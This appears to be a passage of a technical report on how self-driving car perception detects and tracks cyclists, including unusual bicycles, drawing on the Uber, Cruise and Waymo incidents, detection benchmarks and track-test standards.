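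*Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes the general trade-off between speed and accuracy. Engineers have to decide how accurate the car's view of its surroundings must be before it acts, and waiting for more certainty can create risk.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash, because the wrong predictions had already used up most of the time. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. If it had reached that rate instantly, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph. The software also wasn't designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

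The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The AEB avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### The operator and the company

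The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Uber's safety practices contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the operator, and it had no safety division. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

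These failures explain why nobody corrected the software's mistake, but not why the software made it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, warn that the nearest human can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for a system's behaviour. The software's part in the crash matters more for a driverless car, which has no operator to step in.

A steady "pedestrian" label would have helped, but so would a system that tracked her movement without using the label. Two seconds of lidar positions would have shown her moving about 3 metres towards the car's lane. Extending that line would have predicted the collision while the car was still about 62 metres away, 20 metres more than it needed to stop. Uber's software is a poor test of whether a car can drive without classifying objects, because it treated anything it couldn't classify as stationary. Aurora's trucks, by contrast,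 track unclassified objects and predict their paths. Uber's software also dates from 2018, so it is weak evidence about today's robotaxis.

### Finding whatever fills the space

Several methods detect objects without naming them. The oldest is the occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A laser pulse lowers a cell's probability if it passes through and raises it if it reflects from something there. Suppose a cell starts at 50 percent, and each reflection multiplies the odds that it is occupied by four, while each pulse that passes through divides them by four. One reflection raises the probability to 80 percent and a second raises it to 94 percent. If the next pulse passes through, the probability returns to 80 percent.

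The grid represents recumbent and upright bicycles the same way, as filled cells. But a distant bicycle returns so few pulses that it may fill hardly any cells. A basic grid also doesn't record which cells belong to the same object or where that object is going, so developers add a velocity to each cell or group the cells into objects and track those.

General obstacle detection software estimates the road surface and flags whatever stands above it. One lidar method divides the ground around the car into patches, fits a flat plane to each, and measures how far every point lies above its plane. This method can easily miss low objects, but a recumbent with a rider on it should stand out clearly.

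Other researchers look for unfamiliar objects rather than raised ones, by training a network on known classes and treating its uncertainty as a sign of something new. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, train their network to be uncertain about unknown objects, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. *LOC* (2025) points out that networks trained on a fixed list of classes are often overconfident about things outside it, and argues that for driving, detecting unknown objects matters more than classifying them finely. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, use signals from inside a detector, without retraining it, to estimate "objectness", the likelihood that a box tightly encloses an object of any category. They tested this on general photographs, not driving data.

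The newest networks, such as Waabi's UnO, which is trained without labels, predict which parts of space will be occupied a few seconds from now. UnO estimates the probability that something will be at any given point in space at any time up to three seconds ahead.

Agro and colleagues tested UnO on Argoverse 2, with the confidence threshold set so that 70 percent of its positive predictions were correct. At that threshold, UnO found 67 percent of the space inside the labelled boxes. The same network found less when it was trained only on labelled boxes. The researchers think this is because it also had to learn which objects belonged to the labelled classes. UnO did much better than earlier label-free models on bicyclists and pushchairs.

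This is fairly good evidence that software can predict where ordinary cyclists will be without anyone labelling them. But the recordings UnO learned from did contain cyclists. Recumbents would be rare in those recordings too, so training without labels still leaves a shortage of examples.

### Results on objects absent from training

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) is a harder test, with lidar recordings of objects rarely found on roads, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained TriO, a successor to UnO, on Argoverse 2 and ran it on STU without further training. TriO uses cameras and lidar, plus radar where a dataset includes it. It learns to separate obstacles from drivable ground using labels that software generates from the shape of the scene.

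The researchers also trained TriO on labels from two methods that look for objects matching a text description, and trained UnO on TriO's geometric labels. They scored the results by points in space, not whole objects.

| Model | Source of obstacle labels | AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriO | Shape of the scene | 81.6 | 71.3 |
| TriO | Text descriptions (OWLv2 and SAM) | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| TriO | Text descriptions (GroundedSAM) | 50.1 | 54.8 |
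| UnO, lidar only | Shape of the scene | 23.1 | 25.5 |

The text-based methods performed poorly even when the researchers specified exactly which objects were on the road. Used directly on STU, they had a recall of no more than 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the geometric labels. Adding "recumbent" to a list of search terms may therefore not be enough to find a recumbent bicycle.

Methods that look for unfamiliarity do much worse on STU. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a deep ensemble, which compares the outputs of several separately trained networks, found only 17.7 percent of the unexpected objects, with a point-level AP of 6.9. To catch 95 percent of the points on those objects, it also had to flag 37 percent of ordinary points, so a car that reacted to every flagged point could hardly drive.

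The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the ensemble had to distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones such as cars, while TriO only had to distinguish obstacles from the ground. TriO's task is easier, but it is closer to what a car must do to avoid hitting something.

Other recent tests are discouraging. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, tested an occupancy model on scenes with added unknown objects. Given one location with an unknown object and one without, the model rated the location with the object as more suspicious 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, recorded 52 scenes, including some at night, in rain and in snow, with ladders, shopping carts, office chairs and other objects absent from training. They found that such objects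 were still a major challenge for current systems.

None of these tests shows how well a car would cope with an unusual bicycle. The benchmarks mostly measure whether software can find an obstacle, because their chairs and ladders stand still. But a recumbent rider is dangerous to misjudge because she moves. Sykora and colleagues describe forecasting the movement of rare objects as understudied. When TriO has radar, it learns velocities from the readings, which capture only the part of a crossing cyclist's speed that is toward or away from the sensor.

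On the other hand, finding the rider is probably the easier half of the problem. A recumbent has wheels, pedals and a person on it, so it should be less unfamiliar to a network than a surfboard. Lidar detectors already locate most rare objects, even when they mislabel them.

### What the class still supplies

Suppose the cyclist from the side street is now riding a recumbent. As before, she is 10 metres from the centre of the car's path and riding towards it at 5 metres per second, while the car is 20 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second. The detector draws a correct box around her in every frame but labels her "other", and the software treats objects with that label as stationary, as Uber's did.

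The car responds only when the front of the recumbent reaches its path. With a car 2 metres wide and a recumbent 1.9 metres long, that takes about 1.6 seconds. By then the car is 4 metres away, but it needs about 13 metres to respond and stop. If it had used the rider's measured speed from the start, it would have had the full 20 metres.

Measured speed is enough in that case, even without a class, but not in every case. Suppose someone is riding a recumbent tricycle uphill at 2 metres per second, with a parked van 10 metres ahead of her. The car is 30 metres behind her and travelling at 10 metres per second, so it will draw level in just under four seconds. Its software has the right bounding box and speed for her but hasn't classified her.

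The tricycle is 0.8 metres wide and its outer edge is 1.2 metres from the kerb. The car plans to pass with its near side 2.7 metres from the kerb, which leaves a gap of 1.5 metres. This would be safe if the rider continued in a straight line. But the van is 2 metres wide, and to clear it by half a metre she has to move out to the strip between 2.5 and 3.3 metres from the kerb. That strip overlaps the car's path by 0.6 metres, and she will have moved most of the way into it by the time the car reaches her. Software that recognized her as a cyclist could predict this move and wait behind her.

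The class also helps the car predict what a stationary rider will do. Someone on a recumbent at a red light is as still as a traffic cone, but she will set off when the light changes. The class helps predict turns too, because a pedestrian can step sideways or turn on the spot, while a bicycle has to follow a curve.

Some of this may not require the label "cyclist". A network trained on raw recordings can learn that a certain shape tends to swing out around obstacles, even if it has no name for that shape. UnO's forecasts include bicyclists who move in and out of traffic, and TriO predicted several possible futures for one bicyclist. Both networks probably learned from ordinary bicycles, though, and nobody has shown that what they learned carries over to a handcycle or a velomobile.

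Passing distance and right of way are harder to learn this way, because they depend on rules as well as physics. A car can safely pass a wheelie bin with half a metre to spare, but Waymo's cars give cyclists at least three feet (0.9 metres). A car turning across a bike lane often has to give way to a rider going straight on, but it doesn't have to give way to a cardboard box in the same place. A car that treats a recumbent as a generic obstacle might therefore avoid hitting it but still pass frighteningly close or cut in front of the rider.

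### Designs that use both

The simplest improvement is to keep an object's history when its class changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber did this after the crash. The revised software used all of an object's previous positions and the goals associated with its current class, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but was then testing only at speeds up to 25 mph.

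When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash in simulation, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber had changed many things at once. The new software recognized her correctly, so the replay doesn't show whether keeping the history would have been enough with the old, unstable labels.

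Another option is to fall back on a coarser class, such as "vulnerable road user". Suppose a detector gives a handcyclist a score of 0.35 for cyclist, 0.25 for pedestrian and 0.10 for wheelchair user, and these scores behave like probabilities. None reaches a threshold of 0.5, so a system that considers each class separately would drop the detection or call it "other". But the scores add up to a 70 percent chance that the object is a vulnerable road user. The car could then leave plenty of room and prepare for more than one kind of movement, and the label would no longer change whenever a different one of these scores became the highest.

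Systems that combine known classes with an "unknown" class have particular trouble with unusual bicycles. In the DriveOSS benchmark, the software first assigns each lidar point a known class, then relabels it as an outlier if its anomaly score exceeds a fixed threshold. A lower threshold catches more strange objects but also relabels more familiar ones. A recumbent bicycle is somewhere between strange and familiar, and if the software relabels it, the car could lose a correct "bicyclist" label, along with the forecast and passing distance that depend on it. Developers can avoid this by storing the class and the outlier result separately, so that an object can be recorded as both unfamiliar and probably a cyclist.

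A car can also run a second system that doesn't depend on the first one's labels. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while Uber's software drove. Zoox's separate collision checker has a similar purpose. Such a backup may prevent a collision with a recumbent rider whom the main software has misjudged, but it acts too late to make the car wait behind her or give her comfortable room.

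## Cyclists seen from the side or riding beside the car

When a bicycle crosses ahead of the car, its side faces the sensors. The whole bicycle is usually in view, but the software may not be able to tell which way it is heading. A cyclist riding beside the car, near the doors or the rear corner, may be only partly in view, and a rider who sits low can be completely below a roof sensor's line of sight. This poor view matters most when the car turns across the cyclist's path or a passenger opens a door.

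### What each angle offers the sensors

A bicycle is easiest to detect from the side. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (Mangubat and Gilroy, 2025) describes a typical bicycle as 1.5 to 1.8 metres long, with a handlebar 61 centimetres wide and tyres 2 to 6 centimetres wide. Suppose a bicycle is 20 metres from a camera whose image is 1,600 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees, and from a lidar whose pulses are 0.2 degrees apart.

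| | Broadside | Head-on or receding |
|---|---|---|
| Width facing the car | 1.7 m | 0.6 m |
| Width in the image | 97 pixels | 34 pixels |
| Lidar pulses across that width | 24 | 9 |
| Each wheel in the image | A circle 38 pixels across | A strip about 3 pixels wide |

The wheels make up 81 percent of a bicycle's side area if each wheel is counted as a solid disc, according to Mangubat and Gilroy. They describe a detector that needs no training and finds bicycles in side views by looking for two ellipses joined by two triangles. Those shapes almost disappear from the front or back, leaving mostly the rider, who looks much like a pedestrian.

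The advantage is smaller for lidar, because many of the 24 pulses pass between the spokes. Radar detects little of the speed of a cyclist seen from the side, because she is moving mostly across its line of sight.

A bicycle looks equally narrow from the front and from behind, but the car has much less time to react to one coming towards it. If the car travels at 10 metres per second and the cyclist at 5, they close a 40-metre gap in 2.7 seconds when they are approaching each other and in 8 seconds when the car is catching up.

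### Why heading is hard to infer

A camera records the bicycle's angle relative to the line of sight, not its direction along the road. Mousavian, Anguelov and colleagues (2016), in *3D Bounding Box Estimation Using Deep Learning and Geometry*, the paper that introduced Deep3DBox, therefore split the problem in two:

heading = direction of the line of sight + angle relative to the line of sight

When a cyclist is far ahead of a car and riding in the same direction, the car's camera records her back. When the car draws level, the camera records her side. The viewing angle has changed by 90 degrees, although she is still heading the same way.

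The apparent shape of a bicycle's wheels is one clue to θ, the angle between its heading and the line of sight. A wheel looks like an ellipse whose width divided by its height equals sin θ. At 90 degrees it looks like a full circle, and at 30 degrees it looks half as wide as it is tall. The ratio is the same at 150 degrees, when the bicycle is coming towards the camera instead of going away. The shape hardly changes near broadside, where turning the bicycle by 10 degrees from 90 narrows a 38-pixel wheel by about half a pixel.

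The worst error is to get the cyclist's heading backwards. A bicycle's two wheels look similar from the side, so the software has to use smaller details such as the handlebar to tell which end is the front. The handlebar makes up only about 1 percent of the bicycle's area in side view, and Mangubat and Gilroy's model was much worse at detecting handlebars than wheels, with an average precision of 32 for handlebars and 78 for wheels.

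The rider's posture is another clue to which way a bicycle is heading, but it could mislead the software about a recumbent. Someone on an upright bicycle usually leans forward, while a recumbent rider has her head towards the back and her feet out in front. A network that learned posture from upright riders might predict that she is heading the opposite way.

If a bicycle is equally likely to face left or right, a network trained to minimize its average error may predict an angle in between, which is wrong either way. Mousavian and colleagues avoided this by dividing the full circle into overlapping ranges. Their network picks the most likely range, then estimates a correction within it. On cars, using two ranges raised the heading score from 0.89 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

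Lidar points from a bicycle seen from the side lie roughly along a line, which shows the bicycle's axis but not which end is the front. Radar usually gives even less information. *Resource-Efficient 3D Shape and Orientation Estimation of Road Users* (2026), a study of a roadside camera and radar, found that most frames contained only two to four radar points per bicycle, though often there was just one. Fitting a shape to so few points gave headings that jumped from frame to frame, so the researchers trained a small network to estimate the heading instead.

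Once the tracker has followed a cyclist for a while, it can largely work out her heading from her movement. At 5 metres per second she moves half a metre between frames, so a sideways position error of 0.2 metres changes her apparent heading by 22 degrees. Over half a second, the same error changes it by less than 5 degrees. But the tracker can't use movement when a cyclist has just come into view or is waiting to set off.

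### Heading errors in 2016 and now

Fairley reported that Deep3DBox scored 89 percent for cars and 74 percent for bicycles on detection, and 88 and 59 percent on heading. The detection figures are average precision (AP) scores on the KITTI dataset. The heading figures are the detection scores multiplied by a heading score, so they aren't the percentage of objects oriented correctly. The heading score is the average of (1 + cos Δ) ÷ 2, where Δ is the heading error. A perfect heading scores 1, a backwards one scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

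| | Cars | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score (AP) | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| Detection and heading combined | 88.8 | 59.9 |
| Heading score alone | 0.997 | 0.80 |
| Error that would give this score if it were the same for every object | 7° | 53° |

The detector was therefore much worse at estimating cyclists' headings, but this doesn't mean it got 41 percent of them wrong. A score of 0.80 could mean that every heading was off by 53 degrees, or that 80 percent were perfect and 20 percent were backwards. A car could cope with the second detector most of the time, but about one cyclist in five would appear to be facing backwards.

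Mousavian and colleagues blamed the shortage of cyclist examples, since they had 1,144 labelled cyclists and 18,470 cars. When they trained the network on only 1,100 cars, its heading score for cars fell from 0.98 to 0.90. That is still higher than the 0.80 for cyclists, so the shape of bicycles may also have lowered the score, although the two scores come from different test sets. SubCNN, a rival detector that used three-dimensional shape models, scored about 0.90 on cyclists.

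More recent papers report the average heading error on nuScenes directly. *nuCarla* (Qiao, Cao and Liu, 2025) reports it for BEVFormer, a camera-only detector from 2022, and *MambaFusion* (2026) reports it for a newer detector that also uses lidar. Both papers give the error in radians, converted here to degrees.

| Detector | Sensors | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
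| BEVFormer | Cameras | 28° | 25° | 25° | 4° |
| MambaFusion | Cameras and lidar | 13° | 6° | 11° | 3° |

Bicycles have the largest errors in both rows. MambaFusion's figures may be too low, because the average error across all classes is almost twice as large in the paper's other tables.

The nuScenes measure also covers only objects that the detector found, and only two-wheelers within 40 metres, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). However, most of the bicycles in nuScenes have no rider. Errors may be smaller for ridden bicycles, because a rider's posture and movement can show which end is the front.

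Qiao and colleagues also trained and tested BEVFormer on simulated scenes in which every bicycle had a rider, and its error for bicycles fell to 2 degrees. They attribute the drop to a more balanced mix of road users and a simpler environment. The simulation had only three bicycle models, though, so the network could have learned each one individually.

If a cyclist rides straight ahead at 5 metres per second and the software misjudges her direction by 13 degrees, its forecast of her position two seconds later will be 2.2 metres too far to one side. For a rider in a bike lane 1.5 metres from the car, the software could predict a collision that won't happen or miss one that will.

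### What a roof sensor misses beside the car

A sensor on the roof has a good view of distant traffic, but the roof blocks its view of the ground next to the doors. The lowest height it can detect at a given distance from the car is:

z = h − (H − h) × d ÷ w

where h is the height of the roof, H is the height of the sensor, w is half the car's width and d is the distance from the car's side. Qiao and colleagues list the nuScenes car, a Renault Zoe, as 1.56 metres high and 1.78 metres wide. Suppose its lidar is in the middle of the roof and 30 centimetres above it, and treat the car as a rectangular box.

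Two cyclists might be riding beside the car. One is on an upright bicycle, with the top of her helmet 1.7 metres above the road. The other is on a low recumbent, with the top of her helmet at 1 metre, which is lower than on an average recumbent and close to the helmet height of a handcyclist.

| Distance from the car's side | Lowest height in view | Upright rider | Low recumbent rider |
|---|---|---|---|
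| 0.5 m | 1.39 m | Top 31 cm in view | Hidden |
| 1 m | 1.22 m | Top 48 cm in view | Hidden |
| 2 m | 0.89 m | Top 81 cm in view | Top 11 cm in view |
| 3 m | 0.55 m | Top 115 cm in view | Top 45 cm in view |
| 4.6 m | 0 m | All in view | All in view |

The recumbent rider is completely hidden until she is about 1.7 metres from the car. The upright rider is never completely hidden, but at 1 metre the lidar reaches only her head and shoulders. The bicycle's wheels are out of view, so the software could mistake her for a pedestrian.

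Small changes to the car noticeably affect what the lidar can detect. Real cars are narrower at the roof than at the doors, and if the roof's edge is 60 centimetres from the centre line, the lidar can just reach the top of the recumbent rider's helmet at 1 metre. Raising the sensor another 30 centimetres on the original box-shaped car has a similar effect. However, the angle of the lowest beam also limits how far down a lidar can detect objects. If that beam points 15 degrees below horizontal, it passes about 1.35 metres above the ground at the same distance, whatever the shape of the roof.

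Sensors also have a minimum range. Light takes less than 7 nanoseconds to travel to an object 1 metre away and back, and a laser pulse can last several nanoseconds, so the reflection may arrive while the lidar is still recovering from stray light inside its housing. Long-range lidars often discard the nearest reflections for this reason, which can leave a gap in coverage close to the sensor even where nothing blocks its view.

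The usual remedy is to put short-range sensors on the sides of the car. A lidar mounted on the bodywork 0.8 metres above the road, that sees from 45 degrees below horizontal to 45 degrees above, would cover everything up to 1.8 metres high at a distance of 1 metre, including the whole height of the recumbent. Waymo's sixth-generation hardware includes such short-range lidars, so the example of a single roof sensor doesn't apply to it. The example is closer to research datasets such as nuScenes, whose public version has only the roof lidar.

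Published scores are of little use for judging how well a detector finds cyclists right beside the car. The MambaFusion detector's average AP across all classes is higher within 20 metres (80.0) than beyond 30 metres (56.0), but the strips within 2 metres of a car's sides make up only about 1 percent of the area within 20 metres. A detector could miss most of the cyclists in those strips and still score well.

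In another MambaFusion test, removing part of the lidar's field of view lowered the detector's average AP from 74.9 to 46.0, even though it still had its cameras. The average AP of BEVFusion, an older detector, fell from 68.5 to 27.2.

### When only part of the cyclist is in the image

Cameras on the side of the car can cover the area that the roof blocks, but a bicycle this close may not fit in the image. At a distance of 1 metre, a camera with a 70-degree view captures a width of only 1.4 metres. Fitting a 1.9-metre recumbent in the image at that distance requires an 87-degree view, and a 2.5-metre tandem requires 103 degrees. Wide-angle lenses can cover these angles, but they distort shapes near the edge of the image.

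A bicycle cut off by the edge of the image is harder to locate as well as to recognize. Deep3DBox, for example, calculates an object's position by fitting a three-dimensional box inside the flat box in the image. If the flat box ends at the edge of the image instead of at the back wheel, the calculated position can be wrong.

Partly visible objects also make detectors hard to score. Finkbeiner and colleagues compared the centres of boxes instead of their overlap, because overlap was unstable when a low-mounted lidar had only a partial view. They also considered recall more important than precision for vulnerable road users, since missing one is more dangerous than reporting one who isn't there.

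Detectors may also have few examples of cyclists near the edges of the image to learn from. In *Monocular Cyclist Localization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tang (2023) combined web and synthetic images into a dataset of 20,406 cyclist images. Most of the cyclists were in the lower middle of the image, with few near the edges. Tang judged from example images that his detectors still handled partly visible cyclists adequately, but he didn't measure this.

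Datasets record only roughly how much of a cyclist is visible. According to Mangubat and Gilroy, the Tsinghua-Daimler cyclist dataset relies on human judgement to label cyclists as less than 10 percent, 10 to 40 percent, or 40 to 80 percent hidden. They propose adding up the visible parts of the bicycle instead, so that a bicycle with only one wheel in view counts as about 41 percent visible. The method would make results easier to compare, but it leaves out the rider, who may be all that a roof sensor can detect.

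A rider can also be split between two cameras, with her front wheel in one image and her back wheel in the next. Software that processes each image separately may report two partial objects or none. BEVFormer and similar networks reduce this problem by combining current and earlier images from all the cameras into a single map of the area around the car. But they can't fill a gap that no camera covers, and cameras whose views overlap 10 metres away may still leave a gap right next to the car.

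Using earlier frames could help with that. The car has usually detected a cyclist before she is beside it, because either it caught up with her or she came up from behind. If she enters the gap and doesn't come out, the software should treat her as still there. A tracker that simply continues her previous motion won't do this. If she was riding at 5 metres per second and stops beside the rear door at a red light, the tracker will place her 10 metres ahead after two seconds.

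Testing whether a car detects a cyclist while overtaking requires recordings of complete passes. Odenwald and Beeking (2024) point out in *SaBi3d* that nuScenes scenes last only about 20 seconds and are unlikely to include a whole overtaking manoeuvre. They recorded 59 complete manoeuvres in Salzburg from a bicycle fitted with five lidars. But they labelled the cars, not the cyclists, so their data can't be used to test whether a car would detect the rider.

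### A right turn across a cyclist

Where traffic drives on the right, a "right hook" happens when a car turns right across the path of a cyclist going straight. In Britain the equivalent is a left turn.

Suppose a cyclist is riding beside a car, with their fronts level, 20 metres before the point where the car will cross her bike lane. She rides at a steady 5 metres per second. The car slows steadily from 10 to 4 metres per second and reaches the lane in 2.9 seconds. By then she has covered 14.3 metres and is 5.7 metres from the crossing point, just behind the car's rear bumper. She will reach the crossing point about a second later, while the car is still across the lane, and ride into its side.

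During those few seconds, the cyclist moves from the front sensors' view to the side sensors' and then the rear sensors'. She is beside the car for only about a second. If the tracker loses her there, it has to start tracking her again from a narrow, head-on view just as the car begins to turn. Even at 4 metres per second, the car needs about 3.3 metres to respond and stop, so the software should detect her before the front of the car enters the lane.

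Her heading also matters during the turn. If the software wrongly estimates that she is turning right too, it may predict that she will stay beside the car instead of riding into it. The safest plan is to slow down earlier and turn behind her, which avoids having to track her through the side view.

This problem is worse for truck drivers, because the trailer blocks more of their view as they turn. Tang cites research in which truck drivers checked their blind-spot mirrors correctly only about half the time. He tested a $200 warning device by having a cyclist ride past cameras in three positions along an imaginary truck. A camera at the right-hand mirror worked best. The test was small and the cameras didn't move, but it suggests that a cheap detector can find an ordinary cyclist beside a vehicle if a camera has a clear view.

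Some side collisions happen even though the car has detected the cyclist. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in Palo Alto, California, in which a Waymo car turning right stopped in a crosswalk to give way to a cyclist. The cyclist, who had entered against a red light, hit the car's right side and suffered minor injuries. The article suggests that the collision might not have happened if the car had kept moving.

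### A passenger opens a door

Dooring, in which someone opens a car door into a cyclist's path, was common long before robotaxis. Waymo cites 203 such collisions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2015. A robotaxi has no driver to check the mirror or tell passengers to wait, so it has to detect approaching cyclists with its sensors and warn passengers itself.

To give a warning in time, the car has to detect cyclists out to at least 24 metres behind it. A cyclist riding at 6 metres per second who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop. If the passenger opens the door two seconds after the car decides whether to give a warning, the cyclist will have ridden another 12 metres by then.

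At that distance she is nearly head-on to the rear sensors, and a lidar with pulses 0.2 degrees apart sends only about seven across the width of her handlebar. Parked cars may hide a low recumbent completely. A short-range lidar on the door would detect her too late, so preventing dooring requires both good long-range coverage behind the car and close coverage beside it.

Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, in June 2025 over a crash of this kind. Her account, in Bay Area Bicycle Law's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), consists of allegations, not court findings.

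Hanki alleges that she was riding in a marked bike lane on 7th Street on 16 February 2025. A Waymo car had stopped beside the lane, in a no-stopping zone, to let out four passengers. One of them opened the rear left door into her path. At the same time, she alleges, a second Waymo car was moving across the bike lane towards the kerb, which left her no room to avoid the door. She hit the door, was thrown against the second car and was seriously injured.

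The complaint describes a Waymo feature called Safe Exit, which is supposed to detect nearby cyclists and pedestrians and warn passengers who are getting out. Hanki alleges that the passenger got no warning of her approach, and that the system therefore malfunctioned, failed to engage or had a design flaw.

Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the sensors missed her. The software might have detected her but predicted that she would pass at a safe distance, or the warning might have failed. If the second car moved into the lane as alleged, it might have failed to detect her, or detected her and moved anyway. Waymo's sensor recordings could probably distinguish between these explanations. Hoodline (2026) reported in June that the case was still active.

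Better detection can't remove the whole risk, because a passenger can ignore a warning. The cyclist's safety doesn't depend on that warning if the car stops where its doors don't open into a bike lane. But in Futurism's *Waymo Has a Bike Lane Problem*, Christopher White, who runs San Francisco's bicycle coalition, says Waymo cars pull into bike lanes "all the time" to pick up and drop off passengers. Waymo didn't respond to Futurism, though Hoodline reports that the company has called pick-up and drop-off "a complex challenge" and supports more loading zones.

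### The Cruise dragging crash

The best-documented failure to perceive someone beside and under a robotaxi involved a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

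| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car's software stops tracking her, then classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 s | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.3 s | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software commands steering and braking because something occupies the space ahead |
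| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over and drags her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car could have avoided hitting her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. Class-agnostic detection triggered the brakes too late.

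After the impact, the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, which contributed to the software misjudging where she was. The software treated the crash as a side impact, after which the car should pull over. A wide-angle camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped early only because its wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

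The investigators found no hardware or software fault, but the system wasn't designed to handle a person trapped under the car. Koopman argues that the software had enough data to flag this possibility, since a pedestrian had just disappeared close to the car. He thinks the car should have needed a remote operator's permission before it moved again.

A car's body blocks a roof lidar's view of a fallen cyclist, as it did here, and a right-hook collision could leave a rider under the side of the car. Software that misjudged where the car had hit the rider, or lost track of her after she fell, could make the same mistake. An unusual bicycle might make her harder to recognize, because the camera could record wheels and legs in an arrangement unlike any in the training data.

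The crash is much weaker evidence about cyclists riding normally beside a car. Another vehicle had thrown the pedestrian into the road, whereas a cyclist beside the car is usually upright and moving predictably, and the software may already have tracked the cyclist for several seconds. It was also a single crash involving one company's 2023 system, so it can't show how often today's robotaxis miss riders beside them.

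Staying still after a crash isn't always safe either. Understanding AI reports that in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car braked hard but ran over his foot, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the vehicle. A car that has hit a cyclist therefore needs to detect where the cyclist is relative to its wheels, or quickly get help from someone who can find out.

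## What closed-course tests can show

A closed-course test, or track test, sends a real car towards a soft dummy on a private road and records whether the car brakes in time. The result depends on the whole car, including its sensors, detector and brakes. A few runs are enough to expose a large, consistent failure, but showing that failures are rare takes thousands. The standard dummy rides an upright bicycle, so a good result is weak evidence that the car would brake in time for a recumbent or handcycle.

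The published tests described here cover driver-assistance systems in cars on sale, not robotaxis.

### How a track test works

The dummy cyclist, known as a test target, stands on a low motorized platform. The car and the platform carry precise satellite positioning equipment, and the car continually transmits its position to the platform. The platform adjusts its speed so that, if the car doesn't respond, it will hit the dummy at a chosen point on the car, such as the middle of the front bumper. The test driver keeps the car at a steady speed and doesn't brake. The team then resets everything and repeats the run.

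A closed course gives testers a full record of what was around the car, which they rarely have on a public road. They know the target's position to within a few centimetres throughout the run, so they can work out how much time the car had and how much of it the software wasted. They can also put different cars through the same manoeuvre, and nobody gets hurt when a car fails. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the rulebook for Europe's best-known car safety ratings, allows a cyclist target to deviate from its set speed by no more than 0.5 km/h.

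Conditions on the track are easier than on most streets. For its standard daytime tests, Euro NCAP requires a dry road and bright, even light, and testers can't drive into the sun. They must keep the surroundings clear of anything that might confuse the sensors, apart from obstructions that belong to the test. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, because a car that misses a lone cyclist on an empty track will probably do no better in traffic. A pass doesn't show that the car would detect the same cyclist in front of a row of parked bicycles.

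### The standard cyclist target

The International Organization for Standardization specifies the cyclist target in ISO 19206-4, *Road vehicles* (2020). The target represents an average cyclist on an average utility bicycle and comes in two sizes, a man of average build and a child of six or seven. In one American test, the adult version had wheels 70 centimetres across, a wheelbase of 123 centimetres and a rider 180 centimetres tall.

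A dummy made of foam and plastic could easily look right to a camera and wrong to a radar. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), a draft of the same standard, describes how to prevent this:

1. Measure the radar return from real people on real bicycles, at several distances and angles.
2. Set an upper and a lower limit around those measurements.
3. Measure the target in the same way and check that its return stays between the limits.

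Radar can detect the different speeds within a rolling wheel, so the target's wheels must turn at a rate that matches its speed, or the target must reproduce the effect some other way. The legs may pedal or stay still. For cameras, the draft requires non-reflective skin in a natural colour and recommends a non-reflective black long-sleeved T-shirt and non-reflective blue jeans.

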